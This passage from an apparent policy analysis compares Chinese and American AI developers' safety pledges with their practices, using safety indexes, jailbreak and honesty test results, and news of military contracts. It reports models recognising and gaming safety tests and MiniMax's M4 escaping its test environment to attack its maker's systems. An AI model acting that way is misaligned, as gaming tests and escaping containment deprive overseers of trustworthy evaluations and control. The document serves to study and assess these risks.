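The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, exactly six months before DeepSeek published its policy, so DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is out of date. DeepSeek's V4 model also came out too late for this edition. The next edition may not correct either point, because the institute kept DeepSeek in the index for only one more round after its models dropped out of the top ten.

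All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, a category that covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing and rewards for people who find flaws. The reviewers found little or nothing to assess. An F here can mean that a company runs no tests or that it publishes none, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It sent the companies 35 questions to fill these gaps. Z.ai answered, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

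The index also partly rewards agreement with the institute's own views. One indicator records whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised. It is one of 37 indicators, so it can't have changed the grades much. A company's willingness to publish and answer questions affects them far more.

### Good paperwork and safe products

The current harms domain depends least on what companies choose to disclose. It covers models' scores on outside safety benchmarks, protections for users, military work and the record of known incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published safety frameworks, each got a C- there, well ahead of Meta and xAI, which had. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark scores better than expected and credited it with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave.

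A published framework is not a reliable sign of a safe product. But the comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because a company with billions of users will have more incidents that outsiders know about. Reviewers marked it down for harm to children, including a case that ended in a $375 million jury finding. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about severe risks. The institute treats them as a minimum, and one reviewer compared passing them to "basic functionality".

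The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. They called Meta's written policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that forbids people to disparage it. In the previous edition, from December 2025, the institute had already reported a "persistent gap" between companies' published frameworks and their safety practices.

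These judgements concern American companies more than Chinese ones, largely because the American companies have published more for reviewers to compare with their conduct. An outsider can catch Meta breaking the spirit of its whistleblowing policy. Z.ai and DeepSeek had published no such policy, so their grades depended on how each reviewer treated the lack of evidence. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation. Megvii's ethics committee is similarly hard to fault because it has made no decisions public.

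### How the models behave in tests

Concordia AI avoids some of these problems by testing the models itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor covers 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers and four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores each model's dangerous abilities and safeguards in each area, then combines the two scores into a risk index.

The first results, for the third quarter of 2025, were poor almost everywhere. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports a test of 31 jailbreak methods in which a higher score means stronger safeguards. Only 40% of the models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT were the only model families that stayed above 80 throughout. All the Chinese families fell short of this, as did every other American and European one.

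On an honesty benchmark, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI regards dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its own abilities or actions.

It also found that refusal rates had barely improved over the previous year, during which some companies signed the 2024 Safety Commitments. A burst of new safety work prompted by the pledge might have raised those rates. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because the overall figure combines the signatories with companies that never signed.

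When Concordia AI released its first-quarter report on 29 May 2026, it said that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so new tests or scoring may account for part of the increase.

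A company could truthfully report progress on its safety pledge while its models become more dangerous. As a simplified example, suppose a model can complete 20 of 100 attack tasks and goes along with half of all harmful requests. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 10. Its successor can complete 60 tasks but goes along with only 30% of harmful requests, which gives 18. The risk has almost doubled even though the safeguards are considerably better.

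The split between misuse and loss of control fits the view that companies do what the state requires. Chinese providers must pass a refusal test before launching a public chatbot, and no binding rule requires them to test whether a model resists shutdown. But the results also cover American developers, who face different rules. Misuse may simply be the easier problem, because training a model to refuse a known kind of request is less difficult than finding out what it would do unsupervised.

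Such scores are also less reliable when a model recognises the test, as DeepSeek V4 Pro often did. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the same level as American models. Improved scores in 2026 may therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests. This affects private tests as much as published ones, so a developer could sincerely but wrongly believe that it had kept a promise to make its model safe.

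### Companies that signed and companies that did not

The Seoul Commitments, which had a deadline, are the strongest evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. Only three frontier developers had published a safety framework before the summit in May 2024. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, the year of the deadline, to at least 12. METR also counted 12, at a time when 20 companies had signed the commitments.

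Part of the increase probably came from companies anticipating binding rules in Europe and California. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. Still, a promise to publish a particular document by a set date is easy to check, and many companies kept theirs.

None of the twelve developers on METR's list is Chinese, although three of the 20 signatories were. The signatories made the same promise with the same deadline, so something about their circumstances must explain why the results were so different. American developers risked criticism from their own employees, customers and legislators if they ignored the deadline. Z.ai could miss it with little trouble at home, where regulators were asking for other documents.

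Z.ai and Alibaba both signed the 2024 Safety Commitments, but only Z.ai also signed in Seoul. In the July 2026 index, Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87. If Z.ai's extra signature had changed much, one would expect a bigger gap, especially since Z.ai had also answered the institute's survey. But two companies can't establish a general rule, and these two differ in size and business.

The grades are also an imperfect test because reviewers gave companies without frameworks some credit for having signed relevant safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". A signature could therefore raise a grade slightly even if the company did nothing differently. Researchers would have to subtract this credit before treating any higher grades among signatories as evidence that pledges work.

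Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F and Z.ai's from D to D-, while Alibaba's stayed the same. All three had signed the 2024 Safety Commitments a year or more before. The institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions, and expectations rise as models become more capable, so the lower grades don't show that either company became less careful. But they make it hard to argue that the pledge was producing steady improvement visible to outsiders.

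ByteDance may have acted on a safety pledge, but slowly. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that the company had a new safety department, almost two years after its cloud arm had promised specialised safety teams. The company may have had smaller teams before then, and the pledge may not be the reason for the new department.

### When keeping a promise is expensive

Promises about military work are a harder test, because a company that keeps them can lose large contracts. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their AI but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Google could abandon the limits in its 2018 principles when the market changed, and the principles set no penalty for doing so.

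Anthropic's case shows that a company can keep a narrower limit. Because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. A company that cared only about its reputation might have chosen vaguer wording and kept the money. Anthropic's remaining limits are hard to monitor, though. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he did not know how the system had been used. He also maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

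No comparable case involving a Chinese developer is known. American officials have accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai of supporting the Chinese military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny. There is no public record of any of the three turning down a government contract on principle.

The nearest Chinese equivalent came in December 2026, when MiniMax, another signatory of the 2024 Safety Commitments, restricted some abilities in the public version of its new flagship model, M4, and offered them only to a limited group of Chinese research institutions. Ma (2026) gives the company's reasons in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article for the state-run Global Times. In tests and training, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known break, and had found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software.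 It had also combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, after which the company strengthened its defences.

MiniMax gave up some of the model's appeal to ordinary customers and published an alarming list of findings. The list also advertises the model's abilities, so MiniMax may have sacrificed less than it seems. The findings are MiniMax's own, and Ma mentions no outside test of whether the public version lacks the restricted abilities.

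The 2024 Safety Commitments would have let MiniMax release everything and Z.ai publish GLM-5.3 on the first day. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that Moonshot, which had not signed the commitments, had taken a similar step by curbing cyber offence in its Kimi models. Signatories and a non-signatory thus began to restrict hacking abilities within a few months of one another. The models' growing abilities explain this timing better than a pledge from 2024 does.
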